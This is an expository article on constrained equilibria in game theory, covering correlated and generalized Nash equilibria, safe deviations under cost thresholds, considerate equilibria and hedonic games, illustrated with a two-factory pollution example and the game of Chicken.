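# Equilibria in which players may deviate only safely

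## Games, equilibria and limits on what players may do

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other people, firms or states choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no participant can do better by changing only its own part. The textbook version puts no limit on that change, but many real participants have fewer options. A factory works under an emissions cap, a bidder has a budget, and how much either can still emit or spend may depend on how much others have already used.

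Constrained equilibria cover these cases. The agreed play must itself be safe, and it need only withstand deviations that are also safe. This makes equilibrium harder to reach in one way, because play that breaks a limit is ruled out, and easier in another, because a tempting deviation no longer matters if it would break a limit.

### Nash equilibrium and correlated play

A finite game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, from which the player draws independently of the others. A Nash equilibrium (Nash, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, 1950) is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise its expected payoff by deviating, that is, by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.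 When driving, for example, keeping to the right is best for you if everybody else does so (Dasgupta and Maskin, *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem*, a 2015 commentary). Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

Players who randomise independently cannot coordinate, and a mediator can do it for them. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over whole combinations of actions. The mediator draws one combination and privately recommends to each player its own part of it. If no player gains by reacting to its recommendation with some other action, the correlated strategy is a correlated equilibrium. Written out, for every player i and every two of its actions a and b,

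Σ p(a, r) · [u_i(a, r) − u_i(b, r)] ≥ 0,

where r runs over the other players' actions, p is the probability that the mediator draws that combination and u_i is player i's payoff.

*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) works through the game of Chicken, which illustrates the condition. Each of two players is either peaceful or aggressive. Two peaceful players get 8 each, two aggressive players get nothing, and an aggressive player facing a peaceful one gets 10 while the other gets 3. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each is peaceful with probability 3/5 and averages 6. Suppose instead that a mediator picks, with equal probability, one of the three combinations in which at least one player is peaceful, and recommends to each player their part in it. A player told to be aggressive knows that the other was told to be peaceful, so obeying gives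 10 and disobeying gives 8. For a player told to be peaceful, the other is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, so obeying averages 5.5 and disobeying averages 5. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 7.

A coarse correlated equilibrium imposes a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Each player must decide before hearing its recommendation whether to follow it or commit to a fixed strategy, and no such commitment may increase the player's expected payoff. In Chicken, committing to Aggressive would average 6.67, which is below the 7 from following the recommendations. With two actions per player and no constraints, the two conditions coincide, because committing to Aggressive changes only what the player does after hearing "Peaceful". With three or more actions, they can differ. Both notions are examples of a Phi-equilibrium, in which no deviation from a specified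 set, written Phi, increases a player's expected payoff.

### Costs, thresholds and the word "safe"

*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives each player one or more costs besides its payoff. A cost assigns a number to every combination of actions, and the player's constraint holds when the expected cost is at or below a threshold. The paper sets every threshold at zero, which loses no generality because any other threshold can be subtracted from the cost. A correlated strategy is safe when it satisfies all players' constraints. A constrained Phi-equilibrium is a safe correlated strategy from which no player gains by a safe deviation in Phi. Papers differ on whose constraints a safe deviation must respect.

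When players choose independently, the corresponding notion is the generalized Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the strategies available to each player depend on what the others play. Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) uses the term "safe equilibrium" differently, to mean robustness to opponents who play irrationally with some fixed probability.

Boufous and colleagues explain why it is not enough to take the ordinary equilibria and discard those that break a limit. Some safe play is excluded from the ordinary equilibria only because a player would gain from a deviation that the limits forbid, and it seems odd not to call such play an equilibrium. A small game shows how much this can matter.

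### The factory game

In this invented example, two factories share a lake, and each runs Clean or Dirty. Each factory earns 3, gains 1 if it runs Dirty, and loses 3 if the other runs Dirty. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Each cell lists factory 1's payoff first.

| | Factory 2 clean | Factory 2 dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory 1 clean** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Factory 1 dirty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

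Factory 1 runs dirty with probability p1 and factory 2 with probability p2. On average, factory 1 earns 3 + p1 − 3·p2 and factory 2 earns 3 + p2 − 3·p1. Each factory therefore gains by raising its own probability, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a constraint, the only equilibrium is for both factories to run dirty and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both ran clean.

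Now suppose a regulator caps pollution at p1 + p2 ≤ 1. The cost of an outcome is the number of dirty factories, so the expected cost is p1 + p2 and the threshold is 1. The cap is a shared constraint because it limits joint play to one feasible set that applies to both factories.

Given p2, factory 1 may choose any p1 between 0 and 1 − p2. Its earnings still rise with p1, so its best safe choice is p1 = 1 − p2. Likewise, factory 2's best safe choice given p1 is p2 = 1 − p1. These two conditions are the same equation, so every pair with p1 + p2 = 1 is an equilibrium. Pairs with a sum above 1 break the cap. Pairs with a sum below 1, including the case where both factories run clean, are not equilibria, because either factory could safely run dirty a little more often.

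The cap therefore replaces a single equilibrium with a line of them. At one end, factory 1 always runs dirty and earns 4 while factory 2 earns nothing. At the other end the roles are reversed, and in the middle each runs dirty half the time and earns 2. The definition gives no reason to prefer one point on the line to another.

At the middle point, running dirty all the time would raise factory 1's payoff from 2 to 2.5, and only the cap prevents it. This differs from the stability of a Nash equilibrium, where a player stays put because no other strategy would give it a higher payoff.

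Randomised deviations also matter more than in ordinary games. Without constraints, it is enough to check deviations to a single definite action, as Bernasconi and colleagues note, but with constraints it is not. Suppose p1 = 0.2 and p2 = 0.5. This pair is not an equilibrium, because factory 1 can safely raise p1 to 0.5 and increase its earnings from 1.7 to 2. A test that checked only definite actions would miss this, since either factory would break the cap by switching to Dirty outright and would lose money by switching to Clean.

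The cap, as written, limits the average number of dirty factories. If each factory independently runs dirty with probability one half, both are dirty a quarter of the time. If a mediator instead tosses a coin to decide which one runs dirty, they are never both dirty. Average earnings and the average number of dirty factories are the same in both cases, because each factory's payoff here depends only on the two separate probabilities. The coin toss is a constrained correlated equilibrium for the same reason that the middle of the line is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

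The published example most similar to the factory game is probably one in a survey by Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*. Player 1 wants a number x1 as close to 1 as possible, player 2 wants x2 as close to 1/2 as possible, and the two numbers may not sum to more than 1. Without the limit, the players would pick 1 and 1/2. With it, the equilibria are all pairs (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1. Pairs with α below 1/2 also meet the limit exactly, but they are not equilibria because player 2 has more than it wants and would lower its number. In the factory game, neither factory ever has more than it wants, so every pair that meets the limit exactly is an equilibrium.

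### From Debreu to constrained correlated equilibria

The idea started in economics. A shopper picks the best basket of goods she can afford, but what she can afford depends on her wage and on prices, and so on what everyone else does. For reasons like this, Gérard Debreu wrote a 1952 paper that let each player's permitted strategies depend on the others' choices. In Dasgupta and Maskin's account of that paper, a social equilibrium requires that each player plays a feasible strategy and that none gains by moving alone to another feasible one. Every later definition keeps both conditions.

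Debreu also gave conditions under which a social equilibrium exists. Strategy sets must be closed, bounded and convex. Payoffs must vary continuously, and a blend of two of a player's own strategies must give that player at least as high a payoff as the worse of the two. The set of permitted strategies must be convex, never empty, and change continuously as the others change their play. Dasgupta and Maskin attribute the proof's novelty to one half of this continuity requirement, that an option open to a player now stays open, or nearly so, after a small change by the others. The factory game easily meets the conditions on permitted strategies, because factory 1's permitted set is the interval from 0 to 1 − p2, which shrinks smoothly as p2 rises and always contains 0.

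Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used the theorem to prove that competitive equilibria exist. They called the generalised game an abstract economy. Its players are the consumers, the producers and one fictitious "market participant" who sets prices and whose payoff is the value of demand in excess of supply. This participant gains by raising the price of scarce goods, which imitates the law of supply and demand. Only the consumers' permitted sets depend on the other players' choices, through their budgets. Arrow and Debreu showed that the equilibria of the abstract economy are exactly the competitive equilibria of the original economy.

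Some game theorists objected to calling this a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote Ichiishi, who in 1983 preferred "pseudo-game" and saw it only as a tool for existence proofs. He complained that a player must know the others' strategies before it knows its own options, and the others are in the same position. The complaint applies to the factories, because if they choose at the same moment, it is unclear what keeps their probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Facchinei and Kanzow think this view is too narrow. Players may have some mechanism that keeps them inside the limits, and in engineering there may be no actual players. They describe telephone engineers who treat each wire in a cable as a player minimising its transmission power subject to a required data rate. A single decision maker computes the equilibrium and implements it. This reply seems right for the telephone cable, but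 it doesn't specify what mechanism would keep independent players inside the limits.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists when both payoffs and constraints depend on everyone's strategies. He also modelled how players adjust when they are out of equilibrium and showed how a gradient method can find the equilibrium. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* describes his game as one with a single shared constraint, like the lake cap, and derives his existence result from Arrow and Debreu's. Rosen also proved uniqueness for what he called strictly concave games. When the constraint is shared, this means uniqueness only within a special class of equilibria. In Facchinei and Kanzow's two-player example, both objectives are strictly concave, yet there are infinitely many equilibria. Krawczyk (2005),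 in *Coupled constraint Nash equilibria in environmental games*, applied Rosen's idea to environmental compliance, which is the setting of the factory game.

Researchers added constraints to multi-step games somewhat later. *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints*, by Shimkin, studies zero-sum games in which only one player has constraints. According to Bernasconi and colleagues, Altman and Shwartz (2000) were among the first to define generalized Nash equilibria for Markov games, where the state changes from step to step, with each player required to keep its accumulated costs within bounds.

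Researchers combined constraints with correlated equilibrium last. In 2023 Boufous and colleagues published their constrained correlated equilibrium, and Bernasconi and colleagues presented the conference version of their paper. Boufous and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a solution concept of this kind. That looks too strong for games in general, because Bernasconi and colleagues cite a 2015 definition for Markov games by Hakami and Dehghan, which allowed only deviations to definite actions, and a 2022 extension to randomised ones by Chen and colleagues. The two 2023 papers settled the one-shot case. Boufous and colleagues asked which distributions can be equilibria, and found that some lie outside the set of ordinary correlated equilibria, as the line in the factory game does. Bernasconi and colleagues asked how hard such equilibria are to compute. Both lines of work have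 continued. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) returns to play over many steps, and *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to find any equilibrium at all.

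## What makes a deviation safe: whose cost, measured how

A constrained Phi-equilibrium only has to withstand safe deviations, so whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium depends on which deviations count as safe. Definitions differ, and a small change in wording can determine whether a game has one equilibrium or none. The definition by Bernasconi and colleagues is a good place to start because most alternatives change only one part of it.

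### The formal definition

Let z be a correlated strategy, and write z[a] for the probability that the mediator draws the combination of actions a. A deviation by player i is a matrix φ_i with a row for each action the mediator might recommend and a column for each action the player might play. The entry φ_i[b, a] is the probability that the player plays a after hearing b, so every row adds up to 1. If the player always obeys, φ_i is the identity matrix.

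If player i deviates in this way while the others obey, the combinations of actions follow a new distribution, written φ_i ⋄ z:

(φ_i ⋄ z)[a, r] = Σ_b φ_i[b, a] · z[b, r],

where r again stands for the other players' actions. To find how often player i plays a while the others play r, take each recommendation b that could have come together with r, and multiply its probability by the chance that the player turns b into a.

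Player i may have several costs, and c_i(z) lists their expected values under z. With all thresholds at zero, S_i is the set of correlated strategies with c_i(z) ≤ 0, and the safe set S contains the strategies that lie in S_i for every player. The safe deviations of player i at z are

Φ_i^S(z) = {φ_i in Φ_i : φ_i ⋄ z lies in S_i}.

A constrained ε-Phi-equilibrium is a z in S such that, for every player i,

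u_i(z) ≥ u_i(φ_i ⋄ z) − ε for every φ_i in Φ_i^S(z).

When ε = 0, this is the exact equilibrium. When ε is positive, a player can gain at most ε from a safe deviation. Bernasconi and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.01 is one percent of the full range.

The set Φ_i determines the kind of equilibrium. If it contains every matrix whose rows are probability distributions, the result is a constrained correlated equilibrium. If it contains only those matrices whose rows are all the same, the player responds identically to every recommendation, and the result is a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium.

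The coin toss from the factory game shows the definition at work. The mediator picks one factory at random to run dirty and tells the other to run clean. The cost is the number of dirty factories minus 1, which puts the threshold at zero. Any deviation by factory 1 has the form

| | Plays Clean | Plays Dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **Told Clean** | 1 − q | q |
| **Told Dirty** | t | 1 − t |

After this deviation, both factories run dirty with probability q/2 and both run clean with probability t/2. Factory 1 alone runs dirty with probability (1 − t)/2, and factory 2 alone with probability (1 − q)/2. The expected cost is (q − t)/2, and factory 1 earns 2 + (q − t)/2. The deviation is safe only if q ≤ t, and then factory 1 earns no more than the 2 it earned before. The same holds for factory 2, so the coin toss is a constrained correlated equilibrium.

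### Whose cost

In this definition, the agreed play must satisfy everyone's constraints, but a deviation need only satisfy the deviator's own. In the 2023 conference version, Bernasconi and colleagues instead required a deviation to lead back into S, so it had to satisfy every player's constraints. In a footnote to the 2024 version, they call that earlier definition incorrect and state that all their results had used the current one anyway.

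The difference can decide whether an equilibrium exists. Suppose there is no lake cap, but each factory needs clean water from the lake. A factory's cost is then the probability that the other one runs dirty, which may not exceed some b below 1. So factory 1's constraint is p2 ≤ b, and factory 2's is p1 ≤ b.

Under own-cost constraints, this game has no equilibrium. Safe play requires both probabilities to be at most b. Factory 1's cost depends only on p2, which it doesn't control, so always running dirty doesn't raise that cost. That deviation is therefore safe, and it increases factory 1's payoff by 1 − p1, which is positive because p1 is at most b. Adding a mediator doesn't create an equilibrium, because a factory that ignores the mediator's recommendations and always runs dirty doesn't change the other factory's behaviour.

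Now suppose that a deviation must be safe for everyone. Factory 1 may raise p1 only to b, and it gains by doing so. The same is true of factory 2. The only equilibrium is p1 = p2 = b, and each factory earns 3 + b − 3b = 3 − 2b. With b = 1/4, each earns 2.5, compared with 1 when there is no limit.

Any deviation that is safe for everyone is also safe for the deviator, so the own-cost rule allows at least as many deviations. Every equilibrium under that rule is therefore also an equilibrium when deviations must be safe for everyone. The water example shows that the converse is not always true.

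Which rule is right depends on who answers for a breach. A bidder who overspends breaks its own budget, so the own-cost rule is natural there. In the water example, the agreement has to protect factory 2's water, but the own-cost rule lets factory 1's deviations ignore it. That makes sense if nobody can hold factory 1 responsible for factory 2's water, and the absence of an equilibrium then means that no agreement that keeps the water clean enough is stable. If a regulator can hold factory 1 responsible, a deviation that spoils factory 2's water isn't really available, and the stricter test for safety fits better. Bernasconi and colleagues can prove that an equilibrium exists under the own-cost rule only because they also assume strict feasibility, which fails in the water example because neither factory has any influence over its own cost.

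Boufous and colleagues avoid the question of whose cost to measure and how by starting from one feasible set R for the joint play. A player may switch to a strategy exactly when the new combination still lies in R. If R consists of all joint play that satisfies every player's constraints, this is the same test as in the 2023 conference version.

### Costs that depend on everyone's actions or only on one's own

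The lake cap and the water limit both make a factory's cost depend on what the other factory does, but many real limits don't. A regulator could give each factory its own quota, letting it run dirty at most half the time whatever the other does. Each factory would then use its whole quota, so p1 = p2 = 1/2 and each would earn 2.

This is the middle of the line of equilibria under the lake cap. Quotas of 0.3 and 0.7 would select a different point on the line. Splitting a shared limit into individual ones therefore determines which equilibrium the factories play, but someone has to choose the split. Individual limits also remove Ichiishi's objection that a player must know the others' strategies before it knows its own options.

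The quarrel over whose cost to count disappears here as well. If each cost depends only on its owner's actions, one player's deviation cannot change another player's cost, so a deviation from safe play that respects the deviator's constraints respects everyone's. The two rules also agree when all players have the same cost, as with the lake cap. They differ only when one player's actions affect a cost that counts against somebody else and not equally against the player itself. For the factory game with independent choices, the equilibria are:

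| What counts as a factory's cost | Limit | Deviations must respect own cost only | Deviations must respect everyone's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dirty factories | 1 | Every pair with p1 + p2 = 1 | The same |
| Probability that it runs dirty itself | 1/2 | p1 = p2 = 1/2 | The same |
| Probability that the other runs dirty | b, below 1 | None | p1 = p2 = b |

Bernasconi and colleagues treat separately the case in which a player's safe deviations don't depend on the other players' strategies, because equilibria are much easier to compute there. Their main example is the coarse correlated equilibrium with this property, which they illustrate with budget-constrained bidding in auctions. Restricting players to coarse deviations simplifies the problem further, because the expected cost to a player who ignores recommendations depends only on the distribution they commit to, so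 their safe deviations are the same at every z. If the player reacted to recommendations, their expected cost would depend on how often they received each one.

### Expected cost or a limit on every outcome

All the limits so far apply to expected values, so under the lake cap both factories may still sometimes be dirty at once. That may be acceptable for pollution that builds up slowly, but not for car crashes.

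Boufous and colleagues use a crossing with two drivers as an example. A driver who waits gets 0, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and if both go they crash and get −1 each. A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. They require that the outcomes where both drivers go and where both wait have zero probability. Obeying the light is then a constrained correlated equilibrium, and so is going on red and waiting on green.

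This does not depend on the payoffs. If one driver goes, the other must wait, and if one waits, the other must go. Neither driver has a safe deviation, so the equilibrium condition holds trivially. For the same reason, it would also be an equilibrium for one driver always to go and the other always to wait, even if crashing gave both drivers a higher payoff. A very tight constraint can therefore make play an equilibrium without giving any player a reason to prefer it.

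The formal definition also covers a ban on an outcome. The banned outcome has a cost of 1, every other outcome has a cost of 0, and the threshold is 0. Because no cost is negative, the expected cost stays within the threshold only if the banned outcome has probability 0. No player can get strictly below the threshold either, so strict feasibility fails.

Bans can also support play that an average limit would not. Suppose the regulator replaces the lake cap with a ban on both factories running dirty at once. If the factories choose independently, the only equilibria are the two ends of the line, where one factory is always dirty and the other always clean. A mediator makes many more equilibria possible. For example, the mediator could tell both factories to run clean 98 percent of the time and tell just one to run dirty the other 2 percent, choosing each equally often. A factory told to run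 clean would like to run dirty, but the other might be running dirty at that moment, and the ban doesn't allow even a small chance of both doing so. Both therefore obey, and each earns 2.98. Telling both to run clean all the time would not be an equilibrium, because either factory could then safely run dirty.

This result holds only if we read "never" literally. Under the lake cap, which limits only the average, the same 98 percent arrangement is not an equilibrium, because either factory could safely run dirty most of the time.

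### Cost averaged over recommendations or checked at each one

An expected cost averages over everything the mediator might recommend, so a player can exceed the threshold after one recommendation if its cost is far enough below the threshold after another. In an example by Bernasconi and colleagues, player 1 always plays the same action, and player 2 has action A, which has utility 1 and cost 1, and action B, which has utility 0 and cost −1/2. The mediator recommends A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Player 2's expected cost is (1/3)(1) + (2/3)(−1/2) = 0, exactly at the threshold, and the play is a constrained Phi-equilibrium. If the constraint had to hold after each recommendation separately, this play would be unsafe, because player 2's cost is 1 whenever the mediator recommends A.

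Averaging over recommendations seems reasonable for a limit like a monthly budget, but less so if each recommendation corresponds to a different situation with its own victims. The same choice arises in games with many steps, where a limit may apply to the total or to each step.

Averaging also makes equilibria harder to check. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, it is enough to check each recommendation separately. A player's total gain from a deviation is the sum of its gains after each recommendation, so if no single change is profitable, no combination is either. With constraints, this shortcut fails because a combination of changes may be safe even though one of its parts is not.

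Boufous and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of Chicken. The mediator's device has three equally likely outcomes, H, M and L. The row player learns only whether the outcome is H, and plans to be aggressive if it is and peaceful otherwise. The column player learns only whether the outcome is L, and plans to be peaceful if it is and aggressive otherwise. Both players are therefore aggressive on H, only the column player is aggressive on M, and both are peaceful on L. The row player's average payoff is (0 + 3 + 8)/3 = 3.67.

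The authors then constrain the game with a list of nine permitted pairs of plans out of sixteen. While the column player keeps to its plan, the row player has these options:

| Row player's plan | Average payoff | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive on H, peaceful otherwise (the current plan) | 3.67 | Yes |
| Always peaceful | 4.67 | No |
| Always aggressive | 3.33 | Yes |
| Peaceful on H, aggressive otherwise | 4.33 | Yes |

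If the row player changes only its response to H, its plan becomes "always peaceful", which the constraint rules out. If it changes only its other response, its plan becomes "always aggressive", which lowers its payoff. The row player can go from 3.67 to 4.33 by changing both responses at once, but a test that looks at one signal at a time would miss this. The column player could also go from 6 to 7, but only by changing both of its responses.

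The list of permitted pairs is artificial and isn't derived from a cost function, but constraints on expected cost work in a similar way. In the factories' coin toss, running dirty after "Clean" is unsafe on its own but safe if the factory runs clean equally often after "Dirty". The two changes also cancel out in payoff, so the factory gains nothing. In a game where running dirty gives a higher payoff after one recommendation than after another, combining the two changes could be profitable.

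Well-known procedures that converge to correlated equilibria track a player's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by replacing one action with another. Boufous and colleagues point out that, because this also tests one change at a time, learning a constrained correlated equilibrium may need a different notion of regret.

### Randomised deviations

Bernasconi and colleagues criticise Hakami and Dehghan's restriction to deterministic deviations, because under constraints a player may then have no safe deviation at all.

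This can happen when limits on two costs push a player's behavior in opposite directions. Suppose a pollution limit lets factory 1 run dirty at most half the time, but it must run dirty at least 30 percent of the time to fulfil a supply contract. Consider coarse deviations, where the factory commits to a plan before hearing its recommendation. Always running clean breaks the contract, and always running dirty breaks the pollution limit. No deterministic commitment is safe, so agreed play in which factory 1 runs dirty 30 percent of the time passes the test automatically. Yet factory 1 could safely commit to randomizing so that it runs dirty half the time, which would raise its payoff by 0.2.

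With only one cost per player, the set of safe deterministic deviations can't be empty in this way. The expected cost of a randomised deviation is a weighted average of the costs of deterministic ones, so at least one deterministic deviation has a cost no higher than that average. Obeying is also deterministic, and it is safe whenever the agreed play is. The set can therefore be empty only if obeying isn't among the deviations, as in the coarse case, or if the starting play is unsafe. Even when the set isn't empty, it may not contain the deviation that would have been profitable.

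Boufous and colleagues use deterministic deviations, meaning that a player's strategy assigns one action to each signal it can receive. The deviations available to a player therefore depend on how detailed its signals are. Under the lake cap, p1 = 0.2 and p2 = 0.5 was not an equilibrium when factory 1 could raise p1 to 0.5. Suppose the mediator now draws the two recommendations independently with these probabilities, and factory 1 hears only "Clean" or "Dirty". Always playing Clean or always playing Dirty doesn't help factory 1, as before, and doing the opposite of what it hears breaks the cap. Factory 2 can't gain from a safe deviation either, so this play is an equilibrium when only deterministic deviations are allowed.

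Now let factory 1 see a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, with the plan to run dirty on 1 and 2. The distribution of play is unchanged, but factory 1 can now run dirty on 1 to 5, which raises p1 to 0.5. So the same behaviour is an equilibrium with coarse signals but not with fine ones. Boufous and colleagues prove that letting players randomise independently on top of their signals adds no new equilibrium distributions, and in this example it removes one. Bernasconi and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on how fine the signals are, which seems a good reason to prefer it.

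### When the cost is harm to others

Some solution concepts rule out deviations that hurt somebody else, without using separate cost functions. In *Considerate Equilibrium*, Hoefer, Penn and colleagues (2011) place the players in a social network whose edges are ties such as friendships or business contracts. They assume that players pass up profitable moves that would hurt their neighbours.

A considerate Nash equilibrium is a combination of definite actions in which no player can raise its own payoff without lowering a neighbour's. Every ordinary Nash equilibrium in definite actions meets this condition. The main concept, the considerate equilibrium, also covers moves by cliques. A clique is a single player or a set of players who are all neighbours of one another. In a considerate equilibrium, no clique can change its members' actions so that at least one member gains and no member or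 neighbour of a member loses.

Suppose an edge joins the two factories, and there is no cap. Switching from clean to dirty costs the other factory 3, so neither will do it, and switching from dirty to clean is unprofitable. All four combinations of actions are therefore considerate Nash equilibria. But two dirty factories could switch to clean together and earn 3 each instead of 1, so that combination, the only Nash equilibrium of the original game, is not a considerate equilibrium. The other three are, including the one where factory 1 runs dirty and earns 4 while factory 2 runs clean and earns nothing.

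That last case shows how the rule differs from a cost with a threshold. Hoefer and colleagues measure harm against what the neighbours get now, and they don't require the current play to be harmless. Factory 1 may not start polluting, but it may continue if it already pollutes. A limit on water pollution would treat both situations alike.

Counting harm to neighbours can also create equilibria in games that had none. Hoefer and colleagues mention a game in which three players choose between two resources, and each player's delay is the number of players on its resource. Suppose two players share one resource and the third has the other to itself. If one of the two switches, its delay stays at 2, its former partner's falls from 2 to 1, and the third player's rises from 1 to 2. The first two players can agree on this, since one gains and the other loses nothing. After the move the players are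 again split two and one, so a new pair can do the same. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the harm to the third player blocks the move. Hoefer and colleagues prove that with strictly increasing delays such games always have a considerate equilibrium on any network, and that one of these is also a Nash equilibrium.

*The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) studies a related rule for the formation of groups. In a hedonic game, players divide into coalitions, and each player cares only about who is in its own. Here, a player deviates by leaving its coalition to join another or be alone. The approach goes back to Drèze and Greenberg's *Hedonic Coalitions: Optimality and Stability* (1980), which contained two concepts of individual stability.

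Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, states Bogomolnaia and Jackson's conditions formally. A division into coalitions is contractually individually stable if any move to another coalition that a player would strictly prefer would leave some member of the old or new coalition strictly worse off. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, give an equivalent version in terms of payoffs: a player may move only if it strictly gains and nobody in the old or new coalition loses. If only members of the new coalition can block a move, the condition is individual stability. If nobody can, it is Nash stability.

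Researchers have varied how much objection it takes to stop a move. In *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025), a player needs support from a set fraction of the members who aren't indifferent to the move, with separate fractions for the coalition it leaves and the one it joins. This gives Nash stability when both fractions are zero and contractual individual stability when both are one. In *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015), one variant lets a player join a coalition if the members' total utility for the newcomer is not negative, so members who like the newcomer can outweigh those who don't. Pagano and Schlenga also consider a rule against leaving a former partner alone, which depends on the size of the coalition left behind and not on anyone's payoff.

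Suksompong credits Ballester (2004) with showing that every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable division. A permitted move makes the mover better off, leaves nobody in the two affected coalitions worse off, and does not affect the remaining players, so total payoff rises with every move. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the players, the moves must end. This argument doesn't carry over to considerate equilibrium, because a considerate move may still hurt players who are not neighbours. Hoefer and colleagues found endless sequences of such moves, even in games that have a considerate equilibrium.

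Restricting deviations enough to guarantee that a stable outcome exists can also make an outcome stable when a player wants to leave it. Suppose Ann would rather be alone than with Bob, while Bob would rather be with Ann. No outcome is Nash stable, because Bob joins Ann whenever they are apart and Ann leaves whenever they are together. If Ann can refuse to let Bob in, staying apart is individually stable. But if Bob can also refuse to let Ann leave, being together is contractually individually stable too, even though Ann would leave if she could.

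## Which equilibria disappear, which appear, and when none exist

A constraint removes equilibria that violate it, but it can also make safe play an equilibrium by ruling out the deviations that had made it unstable. The lake cap did both, replacing the factories' single equilibrium with a line of equilibria.

### What survives a tighter limit

Boufous and colleagues prove that tightening a limit never destroys an equilibrium that remains feasible. Let C′ be a set of permitted correlated strategies, let C be a smaller set inside it, and let z be an equilibrium when the limit is C′. If z also lies in C, it is an equilibrium when the limit is C. Any deviation from z that a player may make under C leads to a point in C, which is also in C′, so the player may make the same deviation under C′. Since z is an equilibrium under C′, that deviation doesn't raise the player's payoff, and changing the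 limit doesn't change the payoffs.

If C′ contains every correlated strategy, the result implies that an ordinary correlated equilibrium that is safe remains an equilibrium under the constraint. The argument also works under the own-cost rule, because lowering a threshold can only shrink a player's set of safe deviations.

The result doesn't apply to equilibria that the tighter limit makes infeasible, and that can be all of them. Suppose the lake cap is p1 + p2 ≤ K. With K = 2 the cap has no effect, and both factories always run dirty. With K = 1.5 the equilibria are the pairs that add up to 1.5, so each factory runs dirty at least half the time. With K = 1 they form the full line from the first section, and with K = 0.5 they form a shorter line. With K = 0 the only equilibrium is the point where both factories run clean. No pair appears under two caps, so every tightening removes all the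 old equilibria and creates new ones. The set grows from a point to a line and then shrinks back to a point, so a stricter rule can leave more equilibria or fewer.

Braouézec and Kiani (2023), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, ask whether binding agreements lead to fewer Nash equilibria. They derive the shared constraint from a separate constraint for each player. If a binding agreement means that nobody may break anyone's limit, the water example partly answers their question by showing that moving from the own-cost rule to the shared one loses no equilibrium and can add some.

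### Where the new equilibria come from

In the constrained game of Chicken from the previous section, the row player gained by switching to being peaceful on H and aggressive otherwise. The resulting play is an equilibrium. The column player is peaceful on L and aggressive otherwise, so (Peaceful, Aggressive), (Aggressive, Aggressive) and (Aggressive, Peaceful) each have probability 1/3, and each player averages 13/3, or about 4.33.

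This is not an ordinary correlated equilibrium. Write P for Peaceful and A for Aggressive, with the row player's action first. Putting the payoffs of Chicken into the general condition for a correlated equilibrium gives four inequalities:

| Who hears what | Condition for obeying | Left side here |
|---|---|---|
| Row, "Peaceful" | 3·p(P,A) − 2·p(P,P) ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Row, "Aggressive" | 2·p(A,P) − 3·p(A,A) ≥ 0 | −1/3 |
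| Column, "Peaceful" | 3·p(A,P) − 2·p(P,P) ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Column, "Aggressive" | 2·p(P,A) − 3·p(A,A) ≥ 0 | −1/3 |

The condition for obeying "Aggressive" fails for both players. A player told "Aggressive" is equally likely to face a peaceful or an aggressive opponent, so obeying averages 5 and being peaceful averages 5.5. Always being peaceful would therefore raise the player's overall average from 4.33 to 4.67. But the list of permitted pairs excludes this deviation for both players, and every deviation it permits averages less than 4.33.

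The list of pairs was artificial, but the same play is an equilibrium under a simpler constraint, which forbids both players from being peaceful at once. A player told to be aggressive is not allowed to switch to Peaceful even occasionally, because the other might be peaceful at that moment. A player told to be peaceful knows that the other is aggressive, and would do worse by becoming aggressive too. Randomised deviations don't help either player, so the play is also an equilibrium under the definition of Bernasconi and colleagues.

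Under their definition, a new correlated equilibrium, one that is stable only because of the constraint, must put at least one player exactly at a threshold. Suppose a player's expected costs are all strictly below the threshold, and it has a deviation that would increase its payoff but break the limit. The player can follow that deviation with a small probability and obey the rest of the time. If the probability is small enough, its payoff rises and its costs stay within the limit.

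This is no longer true with deterministic deviations, as an example from Boufous and colleagues shows. They require the players' total expected payoff in Chicken to reach a minimum. The total is 16 if both players are peaceful, 13 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. With a minimum of 14, they count "both always peaceful" as an equilibrium, because a player who switches to Aggressive brings the total down to 13. But if a player were aggressive half the time, the total would be 14.5, and that player's own payoff would rise from 8 to 9. So this equilibrium exists only because the definition excludes randomised deviations.

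If the minimum is 15, no ordinary correlated equilibrium is feasible, so every equilibrium under this minimum is new. The two "Peaceful" conditions in the table require p(P,A) and p(A,P) each to be at least two thirds of p(P,P), so p(P,P) can't exceed 3/7. The total is then at most 100/7, or about 14.3.

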